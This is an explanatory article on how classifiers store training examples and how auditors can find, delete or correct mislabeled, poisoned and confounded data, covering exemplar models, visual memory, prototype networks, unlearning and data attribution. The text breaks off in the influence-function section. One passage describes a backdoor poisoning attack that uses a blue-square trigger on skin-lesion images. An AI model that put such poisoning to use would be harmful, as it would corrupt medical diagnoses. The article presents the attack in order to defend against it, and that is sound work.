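# Finding, deleting and correcting bad training data in classifiers that store examples in separate units

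## Units that store training examples, and the three kinds of bad data

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "benign" or "malignant" to a photograph of a mole. Engineers usually build one by collecting examples with known labels and running a training algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with those labels. If some of the examples are bad, the program learns from them too, and an auditor will then want to find them and undo their effect. The difficulty of doing so depends largely on where the program stores what it learned from each example. Some classifiers store each training example, or a small known group of them, in a separate part that the auditor can look up, delete or change, but most neural networks have no such parts.

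A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations it receives, and each connection has a weight that multiplies the activation passing along it. One or more hidden layers of units transform the input pixel values, and then an output unit for each label produces a score. During training, the algorithm compares the scores with the correct label and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these changes in a network with several layers.

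### Localist and distributed storage

In a network with distributed storage, each training photograph slightly changes many weights, and all the other photographs change those same weights too. Localist storage keeps each item in its own unit. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) compares distributed storage to carving in stone and proposes using a database of image features and labels instead.

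The two terms come from a long debate in psychology over how to model the mind. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto*, argued that researchers had underestimated localist models while fully distributed ones came to dominate the field. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, restated his definition with small changes: a model is localist for some type of item, such as words or faces, if for every familiar item of that type at least one unit reaches its highest activation when the item appears. This is less strict than the name suggests, since the rest of the model can be distributed to any degree.

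A localist unit may still respond to things it does not store. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 neurons in macaque monkeys that responded to faces. They found that the number of faces they could tell apart from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of cells used, and concluded that the code was distributed. Page disagreed, arguing that a cell that stored his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so it would help distinguish the two without storing either. He reproduced the pattern in a simulated network built to be localist. An auditor who sees many units respond to an image therefore cannot infer that many units store it. Page also allows several units to store the same item, so that the item is not lost if one unit is. This makes bad data harder to remove,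 because an example stored in two units remains after either one is deleted.

Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, replied that a separate unit for every encounter with every object or word was highly implausible as an account of the brain. They agreed that experience leaves traces, but thought these were adjustments to shared connections. This objection matters little in engineering, since a computer can keep a row for each of a million images. Their objection about generalization matters more. A localist layer's ability to generalize depends on the representation that feeds it, because that representation alone determines which stored items count as similar to a new input, and Page had not explained how a system could learn it. In an image classifier, the representation comes from the encoder, the shared layers that turn an image into the list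 of numbers (the feature vector) by which the classifier measures similarity. Encoders are ordinary distributed networks, so if the bad examples helped to train one, traces of them remain in it after their units are deleted.

In his answer to the commentators, *Sticking to the manifesto*, Page maintained that localist models can implement both exemplar and prototype models and that they are insensitive to interference, the damage that learning one item does to others. Cook (2000), in *Localist representations and theoretical clarity*, thought the main advantage was instead that a person can interpret what a localist network is doing, which is also what an auditor wants to do.

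Ordinary training sometimes produces hidden units that each identify a single class. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks on 500-bit patterns in ten classes and looked for hidden units whose activation completely separated one class from the rest. Usually between none and a tenth of the hidden units did so, and very few did when the network had one output unit per class, as most classifiers do. Because these units identify a class rather than an individual example, a network with one unit per example has to be designed that way.

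### The exemplar model of categorization

Psychologists who study how people sort things into categories supplied the clearest design. Nosofsky proposed the generalized context model in 1986, building on an earlier model by Medin and Schaffer. It assumes that people store the individual examples they have met, called exemplars, and classify a new object by its similarity to them. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, give the distance *d* and the similarity *s* between a new object *x* and a stored exemplar *a* as

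$$d(x,a)=\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m\,|x_m-a_m|^r\Big)^{1/r},\qquad s(x,a)=e^{-\kappa\,d(x,a)^p}$$

Here $x_m$ and $a_m$ are the values of the two objects on dimension *m*, which for a mole might be its diameter or darkness. The attention weight $\alpha_m$ determines how much a difference on that dimension counts. With *r* = 1 the differences add up, and with *r* = 2 the formula gives straight-line distance. The sensitivity $\kappa$ controls how fast similarity falls as distance grows. With *p* = 1 similarity falls exponentially, and with *p* = 2 it follows a bell curve.

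The probability that *x* receives label *J* is the share of the total similarity that comes from exemplars with that label. In the notation of Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, slightly adapted,

$$P(J\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in J}N_a\,s(x,a)}{\sum_K\sum_{a\in K}N_a\,s(x,a)}$$

where $N_a$ is the relative frequency with which exemplar *a* appeared in training, and *K* runs over all the labels.

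In an invented example, $\kappa$ and *p* are 1 and every exemplar has appeared once. A new mole lies at distance 1 from each of two stored malignant lesions, at distance 2 from a benign one, and at distance 0.2 from a malignant lesion mislabeled as benign. The similarities are 0.37, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.82, and the model gives "malignant" a probability of 44%. If an auditor deletes the mislabeled entry, the probability rises to 84%. If the auditor instead corrects its label, an operation called retargeting, the probability rises to 92%, because the nearest lesion now counts as evidence for malignancy. Both edits fully remove the error. As long as nobody tuned $\alpha$ or $\kappa$ on the bad entry, the formula after deletion is the same as if the entry had never existed.

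The model was weak as an account of human psychology because it only accumulates examples and never corrects itself. In experiments by Gluck and Bower, one category made up a quarter of the trials and another made up the rest. One feature occurred in 60% of the rare category and 20% of the common one, so people who saw that feature alone should have judged the two categories equally likely. They judged the rare category substantially more likely. The version of the context model that other researchers had fitted to such data cannot produce a probability above 50% for the rare category in this case, whatever its similarity setting.

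Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, kept the exemplars and added learning from error. ALCOVE, which he published in full in 1992, is a neural network with one hidden unit at the position of every training exemplar. Written out with the similarity formula above, its computation is

$$a^{hid}_j=\exp\Big[-c\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\,|h_{ji}-a^{in}_i|^r\Big)^{q/r}\Big],\qquad a^{out}_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,a^{hid}_j,\qquad P(K)=\frac{e^{\phi a^{out}_K}}{\sum_k e^{\phi a^{out}_k}}$$

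The input has value $a^{in}_i$ on dimension *i*, and $h_{ji}$ is the stored value of exemplar *j* on the same dimension. The constants *c* and *q* play the same roles as $\kappa$ and *p*. Kruschke sets *q* to 1, so the activation $a^{hid}_j$ of a hidden unit falls exponentially with distance. The weight $w_{kj}$ connects exemplar *j* to label *k* and may be negative. The last formula turns the label scores into probabilities, and a larger $\phi$ puts more probability on the highest-scoring label. Training adjusts the weights $w_{kj}$ and the attention strengths $\alpha_i$ to reduce the squared error. Nosofsky and colleagues tested the candidate models in two experiments, and only this one accounted for all the main patterns in people's behavior.

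ALCOVE learns its weights from error, so a bad label can change the weights of other units and still affect scores after its own unit is deleted. Suppose two stored lesions are both malignant and have a similarity of 0.6, but someone has entered the second as benign. Training aims for a "malignant" score of +1 on the first and −1 on the second. With attention held fixed, the only weights that achieve this are +2.5 for the first unit and −2.5 for the second. The first weight is inflated to offset the second. If the bad unit is deleted, the first lesion scores 2.5, whereas a network trained on that lesion alone would score it 1. The attention strengths can also retain some effect of the bad label, since all exemplars share them. Storing each example in a separate unit therefore guarantees a clean deletion only if the deleted example had no effect on the remaining parameters.

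### How exactly a unit names its data

Each hidden unit in ALCOVE stands for one exemplar, so an auditor who distrusts a particular photograph knows which unit to remove. Many classifiers use coarser units, such as prototypes. A prototype is a stored reference point that stands for several similar exemplars, or for similar parts of images. If it is the plain average of 50 lesions and someone has kept a list of them, the auditor can subtract the bad one and recompute the average over the other 49. If training produced the prototype through many small adjustments, the auditor cannot subtract one lesion's contribution, and deleting the whole prototype discards the 49 good lesions along with the bad one.

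Someone also has to decide how similar two examples must be to share a prototype. Plaut and McClelland raised this problem in arguing against Page, asking whether the misspelling "ANTARTICA" should get its own unit or share one with the correct spelling. They thought the question showed that the approach was artificial. It also matters in practice to an auditor, because an odd example is often the one worth catching, and a loose similarity threshold merges it into a group of ordinary examples.

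An auditor cannot tell from a classifier's answers alone whether it stores prototypes, and needs to know how the engineers built it. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth taught people to sort descriptions of persons into two clubs. People were most confident when classifying the most typical description of each club, which they had not seen in training. Other researchers took this as evidence that people store something more abstract than instances. But Nosofsky got the same result by fitting a model that stores only exemplars and has a single free parameter. The model's probability of choosing the correct club was 0.865 for the unseen typical descriptions and 0.780 for descriptions that people had seen often.

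A key-value slot is a memory entry with a key, which determines which inputs retrieve the slot, and a value, which the slot contributes to the output. If the key is the feature vector of one photograph and the value is its label, the slot is an exemplar unit. Often, though, a slot serves a whole region of inputs. Kruschke describes a variant of ALCOVE that already works this way, with hidden units scattered over the input space instead of placed on the training examples. Every training example near such a unit adjusts its weights, but the unit keeps no record of which examples did so. An auditor can therefore change what the classifier does in that region but cannot isolate one photograph's contribution.

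### Mislabeled, poisoned and confounded data

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, 1,000 of them malignant. This training data can be bad in three ways.

Some photographs may be mislabeled. For example, a clerk might accidentally enter a melanoma as benign, and a pathologist who checked the file would see the mistake.

An attacker may have poisoned the set by altering or inserting examples. For example, he might paste a small blue square into the corner of 50 malignant photographs and label them benign. The classifier can then be reliable on ordinary images but call any image with a blue square benign. This is a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. Other attackers leave the label correct and change only the pixels, which makes the tampering harder to spot.

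Confounded data contain an irrelevant feature that correlates with the label, even when every label is correct and nobody has tampered with the data. For example, doctors tend to place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 malignant photographs show a ruler and only 90 of the 9,000 benign ones do. A lesion beside a ruler is then malignant 87% of the time and a lesion without one about 4% of the time, so a classifier can score well by detecting rulers. Gale and colleagues give the rule "blue sky implies tanks" as another example, and suspect that such irrelevant regularities are more likely in small categories.

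The fault here lies in the proportions of the whole collection rather than in any single photograph. Removing any one of the 600 malignant photographs that show a ruler leaves the figure at 87%. To make the ruler uninformative by deletion alone, the auditor would have to discard 596 of them, all correctly labeled and together well over half of the cancers in the set. In ALCOVE, much of the damage would also be in the attention strength of the dimension "ruler present", which doesn't belong to any particular exemplar. Exemplar-storing units would probably help least with this kind of fault.

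### What counts as removal

Privacy law has pushed computer scientists to say precisely what it means for a model to forget, since people can demand the deletion of their data. The examples to remove form the forget set, and all the others form the retain set. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, give the usual standard, which is retraining: throw the model away and train a new one on the retain set. A method achieves exact unlearning if

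$$\mathcal{P}\big(U(D,D_f,A(D))\big)=\mathcal{P}\big(A(D\setminus D_f)\big)$$

where *D* is the full training set, $D_f$ the forget set, *A* the training algorithm and *U* the unlearning method. The symbol $\mathcal{P}$ stands for a probability distribution over models. The definition compares distributions because most training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so that even two honest retrainings give different networks. Approximate unlearning only comes close to the retrained model, and the reason to settle for it is cost, since retraining on a very large retain set is expensive.

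Test accuracy can overstate how closely an edited classifier matches one trained without the removed data. Zhang and colleagues evaluate methods by their running time and by the edited classifier's accuracy on test data after removing one randomly chosen example from data sets of between 19,020 and 11 million examples. Removing one example in 11 million hardly changes accuracy, so a method that did nothing would probably pass the accuracy test. Evidence of removal has to come from measurements that the removed examples would have changed.

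Retraining is also a limited ideal for someone correcting errors. If the hospital has 200 mislabeled photographs and the auditor has found 120, the discovery rate is 60%, and even a perfect retraining on the retain set keeps the effect of the other 80. Relabeling should be compared with a slightly different model, one trained on the same photographs with the labels corrected.

An audit of the hospital's classifier then has four steps. The auditor first looks for photographs whose labels clash with those of their neighbors, signs of tampering, and cues, such as the ruler, that go along with a label across the whole set. She then decides which fault, if any, each suspect has. This usually takes a person with medical knowledge, because a rare but genuine melanoma can look exactly like a labeling mistake. Third, she relabels misdiagnosed lesions, deletes photographs with a blue square, and corrects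 for the ruler by adding new photographs or changing the features. Finally, she tests the classifier on lesions close to the relabeled ones, on new images with a blue square added, and on the same lesion photographed with and without a ruler.

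## Building a classifier whose stored examples can be edited

In ALCOVE, a deleted exemplar leaves traces in the output weights because training fits them to all the exemplars together. The simplest way to avoid this is to have no such weights. Geirhos and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an image classifier this way and called it a visual memory. It stores each training image as one row of a database, and adding a row requires no training.

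### The visual memory

The builder starts with a pretrained encoder $\Phi$ and freezes its weights. She passes each training image $x_i$ through the encoder and stores the feature vector $z_i=\Phi(x_i)$ with the label $y_i$. The database doesn't store the images themselves, so an auditor who wants to look at a suspect photograph also needs a record of which file produced each row.

To classify a new image, the program computes its feature vector *z* and finds the *k* rows at the smallest cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Each of these neighbors votes for its own label with a weight $w_i$, and the label with the largest total wins:

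$$d(z,z_i)=1-\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_c\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$$

Geirhos and colleagues compared four ways of setting the weights. They used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation photographs for measuring accuracy. Their main encoder was DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a 300-million-parameter network trained on images without labels. In the table, $s_i$ is the cosine similarity (one minus the distance), and the nearest neighbor has rank 0.

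| Voting rule | Weight of neighbor *i* | Accuracy, *k* = 10 | Accuracy, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Distance | $e^{-d_i}$ | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Softmax | $e^{s_i/0.07}/\sum_j e^{s_j/0.07}$ | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Rank | $1/(2+\text{rank}_i)$ | 83.5% | 83.3% |

The first three rules lose accuracy as *k* grows because they give distant neighbors too much weight. The nearest neighbor has the right label 81.1% of the time, and farther neighbors are steadily less reliable, although even the hundredth does better than chance. Under plurality voting, the farthest 50 of 100 neighbors get half the vote. Distance voting hardly changes this, since a neighbor that is 0.1 farther away loses only about a tenth of its weight. With softmax voting, the same difference cuts the weight by a factor of four. The size of that cut depends on a constant called the temperature, set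 here to 0.07, and other values gave worse results. Rank voting gives the nearest ten of 100 neighbors 48% of the vote and the farthest 50 only 16%.

Rank voting's main advantage is that it is steadier. When each rule uses its best *k*, softmax and rank voting both reach 83.6% with this encoder, and rank voting leads by 0.3 points with CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder trained on images and captions. Softmax voting at temperature 0.07 remains common. *Growing to See* (2026) uses it with four values of *k* between 10 and 200 and reports the highest validation accuracy. Choosing *k* on the same images used to measure accuracy slightly overstates accuracy on new images.

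### The cost in accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues compare a published accuracy of 83.5% for nearest neighbors with 86.3% for a linear classifier on the same DINOv2 features. A linear classifier learns a weight for every combination of feature and label, and all the training images influence those weights. Keeping the images separate therefore lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, which is about 1,400 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation photographs.

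Much of this loss comes from the vote. With the best encoder Geirhos and colleagues tried, the correct label appears among the 100 nearest neighbors for almost 98% of the images. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that reads both images and text, the new image together with its 50 nearest neighbors and their labels. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, whereas Gemini reached only 69.6% from the image alone. However, the decision is less transparent than a vote. An auditor can still delete a neighbor and run the model again, but she can't calculate in advance how much each neighbor counts.

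A larger memory also helps. With only one stored image per class, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 classifies 59% of the validation images correctly. To test memories far larger than ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues added images from JFT-3B, a Google collection, labelled by another classifier, ViT-22B. Errors kept falling up to a billion entries. The curve they fitted implies an error rate of about 42% with a thousand entries, 22% with a million and 15% with a billion. ImageNet's own 1.28 million photographs give about 16%, so on this curve a JFT entry reduces errors much less than an ImageNet one, perhaps because some machine-made labels are wrong or because the photographs resemble the test images less. An auditor of the billion-entry memory would also have to deal with a billion labels that no person has checked.

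The memory can fall much further behind when test images differ from the stored ones. The table gives the accuracy Geirhos and colleagues report on four such test sets, all with DINOv2 ViT-L/14. In the last column, the memory includes JFT images and Gemini also reads the neighbors.

| Test set | Linear classifier | ImageNet memory | JFT memory | JFT memory and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 71.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 69.6% |
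| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 74.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.3% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 78.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 82.3% |

The ImageNet memory trails by more than 11 points on the first two sets and leads slightly on drawings. More varied entries nearly close the gap on renditions, but not on ImageNet-A. A hospital that changes its camera or serves a new group of patients should test its memory on the new photographs, because the memory may trail by more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

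Newer encoders have made nearest-neighbor voting more accurate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, measured 86.6% accuracy on ImageNet with a plurality vote among nine neighbors. They used SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and text. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, reported almost the same accuracy for their encoder, C-RADIOv4-H. Both figures are slightly higher than the accuracy of the linear classifier on the older DINOv2 features.

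Classifiers with distributed storage have improved too. Ranzinger and colleagues report 85.4% for nearest neighbors with the largest DINOv3 encoder, while *DINOv3* (2025) reports about 88% for linear classifiers on that encoder's features at several stages of its training. The gap of roughly 2.5 points is close to the gap for DINOv2, although the two DINOv3 measurements come from different laboratories. EVA-02, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, reached 90.1% in the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, 3.4 points above the best memory. About a fifth of ImageNet's labels have some problem, so small differences between the highest scores are hard to interpret.

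### Prototypes that stand for parts of images

A part-prototype network compares patches of an image with a limited set of stored patterns, called prototypes. Chen and colleagues introduced the first well-known one, ProtoPNet, in 2019. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes how it works. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, a prototype layer measures how closely any region matches each prototype, and a linear layer converts the matches into label scores. Users can then explain a bird classifier's label by showing a wing in the image next to the stored wing patch it resembles.

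Later designs changed most parts of this scheme. ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one class, whereas other networks share prototypes between classes. *ProtoMask* (2025) treats this as a major design choice. ProtoTree replaces the linear layer with a decision tree, and ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025). PIP-Net uses each channel of the encoder's output as a prototype. *OPAL* (2026) describes EPIC, which rewrites the last layer of a trained network as prototypes without changing its predictions. EPIC helps a person understand the network, but what the network learned from each example stays spread over its weights.

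Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, developed a recent version that keeps the encoder frozen and works on ImageNet. The first stage of training uses no labels. It assigns every patch vector $z_{ij}$, where *i* and *j* give its position in the image, to the most similar entry of a codebook and moves that entry toward the patches assigned to it. The second stage learns how strongly each entry $c_m$ supports each label:

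$$s_m=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{\alpha\cos(z_{ij},c_m)}}{\sum_{m'}e^{\alpha\cos(z_{ij},c_{m'})}},\qquad \hat y_k=\sum_m W_{km}s_m,\qquad W_{km}\ge 0$$

The score $s_m$ is high if some patch matches entry *m* much better than it matches the other entries, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the formula favors the best match. The weight $W_{km}$ is the support that entry *m* gives to label *k*. With an ordinary ResNet-50 encoder, ProtoQuant classified 82.5% of images correctly on a set of 200 bird species, compared with 84.5% for the original network. It did better than the original on flowers, with 95.4% against 92.8%.

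These units no longer identify the training data. Janusz and colleagues suggest ten codebook entries per class, which would be 10,000 for ImageNet. If the encoder divides each image into 49 patches, an average entry summarizes about 6,000 patches. The entries also do not store labels, which affect only the shared matrix *W*. If a photograph has the wrong label, its effect on *W* remains even after the auditor finds the photograph.

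ProtoPNet's training moves each prototype onto an actual patch from a training image, but deleting that image does not undo its influence, or that of the many other images that helped determine which patch was used. A prototype may also mix several visual concepts, as *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) notes of PIP-Net, in which case disabling it removes them all. Prototypes can also be unstable. In tests that Janusz and colleagues cite, small changes to the images cut ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. In the same kind of test, the accuracy of ProtoQuant with a vision-transformer encoder fell by only 0.35 points.

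Parts have an advantage over whole exemplars when data is confounded. If one codebook entry responds only to rulers, the hospital's auditor can switch it off, or set its weight for "malignant" to zero, without discarding the 600 cancer photographs in which rulers appear. Janusz and colleagues propose this kind of edit and point out that it requires no retraining. The edit works only to the extent that rulers have their own entry and the other entries don't respond to them.

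### Language models with adjustable locality

The word "localist" is also used in proposals for language models, but with a different meaning. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token influences the prediction. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, divides the input into blocks that stand for semantic categories or rules. A penalty during training discourages attention between blocks. Raising the penalty moves the model toward the localist end of what he calls a locality dial, and lowering it lets attention spread freely. He also proposes a database of rules that operators could edit while the system runs.

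The first tests were small, and their blocks were windows of five token positions rather than semantic blocks. In *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (2025), Diederich trained a two-layer network with 23 million parameters on about two million tokens of Wikipedia text. He trained a separate model for each of five dial settings, so the experiment did not test his claim that users can change the setting without retraining. The fully localist model predicted 79.4% of next words correctly, and the fully distributed model predicted 84.1%. An intermediate setting reached 84.7%, but its attention was almost as spread out as the distributed model's. These accuracies are implausibly high for such a small network on ordinary encyclopedia text, which suggests a problem with the measurement.

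In the follow-up, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million parameters, further on his own book and set block boundaries where the meaning changed. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 7.57 without a penalty, 9.27 with the full penalty in every layer, and 7.87 when the penalty was strong only in the last layers. With five-token windows, it was about 49.5.

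These units limit which parts of the current input the model can combine. They do not store training examples, and what the model learned from any particular document is spread across its weights. An auditor who found a poisoned document in the training text therefore could not remove its effect by deleting a block.

### Choices for the builder

A builder who expects to delete individual examples should store exemplars. Every wrong label then has its own row, but the number of rows an auditor may have to examine grows with the data. Prototypes reduce a million images to a few thousand units that a person could look through, but they mix good and bad examples. Key-value slots, as in MUNKEY and the discrete key-value bottleneck, can keep the memory at a fixed size if many inputs share a slot. If training adjusts the slots' values, the builder should also log which examples changed which slot.

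The choice of encoder affects how much of an example's influence a deletion removes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend training the encoder on safe, general data and putting anything that may later need removal only into the memory. If the encoder learned without labels, as DINOv2 did, a wrong label cannot have affected it, although tampered pixels could have. However, a frozen encoder may fail to capture differences that matter to a dermatologist. Training it on the hospital's photographs could correct this, but then every photograph would influence how the classifier compares all the others. The builder would also have to recompute every stored vector after each change to the encoder.

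A small *k* makes decisions easy to trace. With *k* = 1, a single photograph determines each answer, but one mislabeled photograph can then cause an error. Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy with SigLIP 2 drops from 86.6% to 83.7% at *k* = 1, and that the best *k* across their encoders was between 7 and 11. Under rank voting, two good neighbors can outvote a bad nearest one, since their weights of 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than its 1/2. Geirhos and colleagues found that the number of votes for the winning label among 100 neighbors is a reliable guide to how often the prediction is right. But larger neighborhoods give an auditor more photographs to inspect for each decision, and can hide a bad entry until several similar ones accumulate. One response is memory pruning, which removes or downweights entries that often push the vote toward the wrong label.

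A feature vector of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes at standard precision, so the vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million images need only about 5 gigabytes, but a billion vectors need about 4 terabytes. Keeping fewer images saves space and inspection time. Volkov and colleagues still reached 82.6% accuracy with 100 images per class, about 8% of the training set, but each mislabeled image that remains has fewer correct neighbors to outvote it.

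For a memory the size of ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues compare the new image with every row, which guarantees finding the true nearest neighbors. For a billion rows, they use ScaNN, a program for fast approximate search. An approximate search can miss a close neighbor, so an auditor who tests an edit may see a label change because the search returned different rows. If the index groups or compresses rows using averages over the whole database, a deleted row also leaves a small trace in those averages until someone rebuilds the index.

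## Reading an ordinary network as a sum of its training examples

Most classifiers in use are ordinary networks with neither a memory nor prototypes. An auditor can still attempt an exemplar decomposition, which rewrites the network's output as a weighted sum over its training examples. For any new lesion, the sum would show which training photographs raised or lowered the score, much as a visual memory shows which neighbors it used for a prediction.

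Some researchers call such a list faithful if its sum reproduces the network's output. Others call it faithful if its terms predict how the output would change after removing an example and retraining the network. An auditor may only need the ranking to put bad examples near the top. A decomposition can do one of these things well and the others badly, so each needs its own test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes, for language models, between agreement with retraining and retrieval of examples already known to matter.

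### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived a decomposition that needs only the network's last layer. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector that the earlier layers produce for training photograph *i*, and let $\Theta$ be the last layer's weights, so that the label scores are $\Theta z_i$. Training minimizes the average loss $\ell_i$ (a measure of how wrong the scores are) plus an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights:

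$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\Theta z_i)+\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

Suppose training has reached a stationary point, where no small change to the weights alters this total to first order. The derivative with respect to $\Theta$ is then zero. Writing $g_i$ for the derivative of $\ell_i$ with respect to the label scores of photograph *i*,

$$\frac1n\sum_i g_i z_i^{\top}+2\lambda\Theta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Theta=\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^{\top},\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{g_i}{2\lambda n}$$

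Multiplying by the feature vector *z* of a new image gives its scores as a sum over the training set:

$$\Theta z=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(z_i\cdot z)$$

Each training photograph contributes its coefficient $\alpha_i$, which has one entry per label, times the similarity of its features to those of the new image. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the entry for label *j* is $(y_{ij}-p_{ij})/(2\lambda n)$, where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the photograph has label *j* and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability the network gives that label. A photograph that the network classifies correctly with near certainty therefore has almost no weight in the sum, while one that it misclassifies has a large weight.

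Many networks were trained without the penalty, or their training stopped before reaching a stationary point. For these, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with a penalty, using the original network's outputs as targets instead of the labels. They tried this on VGG-16, a 16-layer network, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Refitting the layer and calculating all the terms took less than a minute, and the correlation between the sum and the original output was almost 1 on both training and test images.

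The representer sum reproduces the network's output, but so do many other sums. If the last layer has 512 features, each label has 512 weights, while CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images give each label 50,000 coefficients. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore produce the same weights. The penalty selects one set, which need not predict what the network would output if it had been trained without a given image.

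Subtracting a training example's term can change a score much more than deleting the example and retraining. Suppose two training photographs are identical, each with a single feature equal to 1 and a target score of 1. With halved squared error and $\lambda=0.05$, training gives the last layer a weight of 0.91, so the photographs score 0.91. Each photograph's term in the decomposition is 0.45. If the auditor subtracts one term, the score falls to 0.45, but if she deletes one photograph and retrains, the score is still 0.91 because the network learns the same weight from the remaining copy. In a visual memory, the two operations give the same result.

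In that example the features stayed the same. In a real network the deleted photograph also helped train the earlier layers, so retraining without it would change $z_i$ for every other photograph and *z* for the new image. If training on a melanoma photograph made the encoder respond to irregular borders, that photograph affects the score of every lesion with such a border, whatever its coefficient. The representer sum omits this effect because it treats the encoder as fixed.

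### Following the whole training run

Path kernels extend the decomposition to all the layers. Domingos proved the general result in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts by a weighted sum of such similarities to the training examples. In gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting the weights *w*, each training example contributes to the change. By the chain rule, the output *f* for a new input *x* then changes at the rate

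$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f(x_i)}\;\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(x)$ lists how much the output for *x* would change if each weight increased slightly. Two inputs are similar if the same weight changes affect both their outputs. Adding up this similarity over training gives the path kernel. The final output is the initial output plus a weighted sum of path kernels. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that the output still has this form when the learning rate varies during training.

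The formula assumes infinitely small steps, whereas real training takes finite ones. The coefficients also depend on the new input, so a training photograph has no single coefficient that holds for all test images. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes both problems for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. The method uses the training gradients from the start of each step, because they determined how the weights changed, and averages the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new. Summed over all the steps, this reproduces the network's output exactly, provided the network gave the same output for every input before training. Setting the last layer to zero at the start ensures this.

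In this exact version the coefficients depend only on the labels, so they can't be used to rank photographs within a class. Everything specific to a photograph is in the kernel, which can't be calculated without the weights from every training step. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.5 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at standard precision. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take about 10 terabytes, and few owners of a finished network will have done so.

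Even an exact path kernel doesn't predict the result of retraining, because it describes only the path that training took. If the auditor deleted a photograph that the program used at the tenth step, the weights would differ at the eleventh step, and so would every later gradient.

Another approach needs less computation because it uses the gradients at only one set of weights, normally the final ones. The similarities between the examples' gradients form the neural tangent kernel, and a simple model fitted with that kernel serves as a surrogate for the network. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel et al., 2023) proposes using such surrogates as explanations. An auditor can refit the surrogate without a suspect photograph in far less time than retraining the network would take. The theory behind the kernel describes infinitely wide networks. In a network of ordinary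 size, the gradients change during training, which the surrogate does not account for.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use tangent features to build a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. They score a group of examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes about a new input when that group is removed. Because the score measures uncertainty rather than label noise, it is probably better at showing which photographs support a diagnosis than at finding wrong labels.

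### Influence functions

Influence functions aim directly at the effect of removal. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The idea is to reduce one example's weight in the training loss by a tiny amount, work out how the best weights shift, and extrapolate to full removal. The estimated change in the loss on a test image *t* after the removal of example *i* is

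$$\Delta \ell_t\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\ell_t^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

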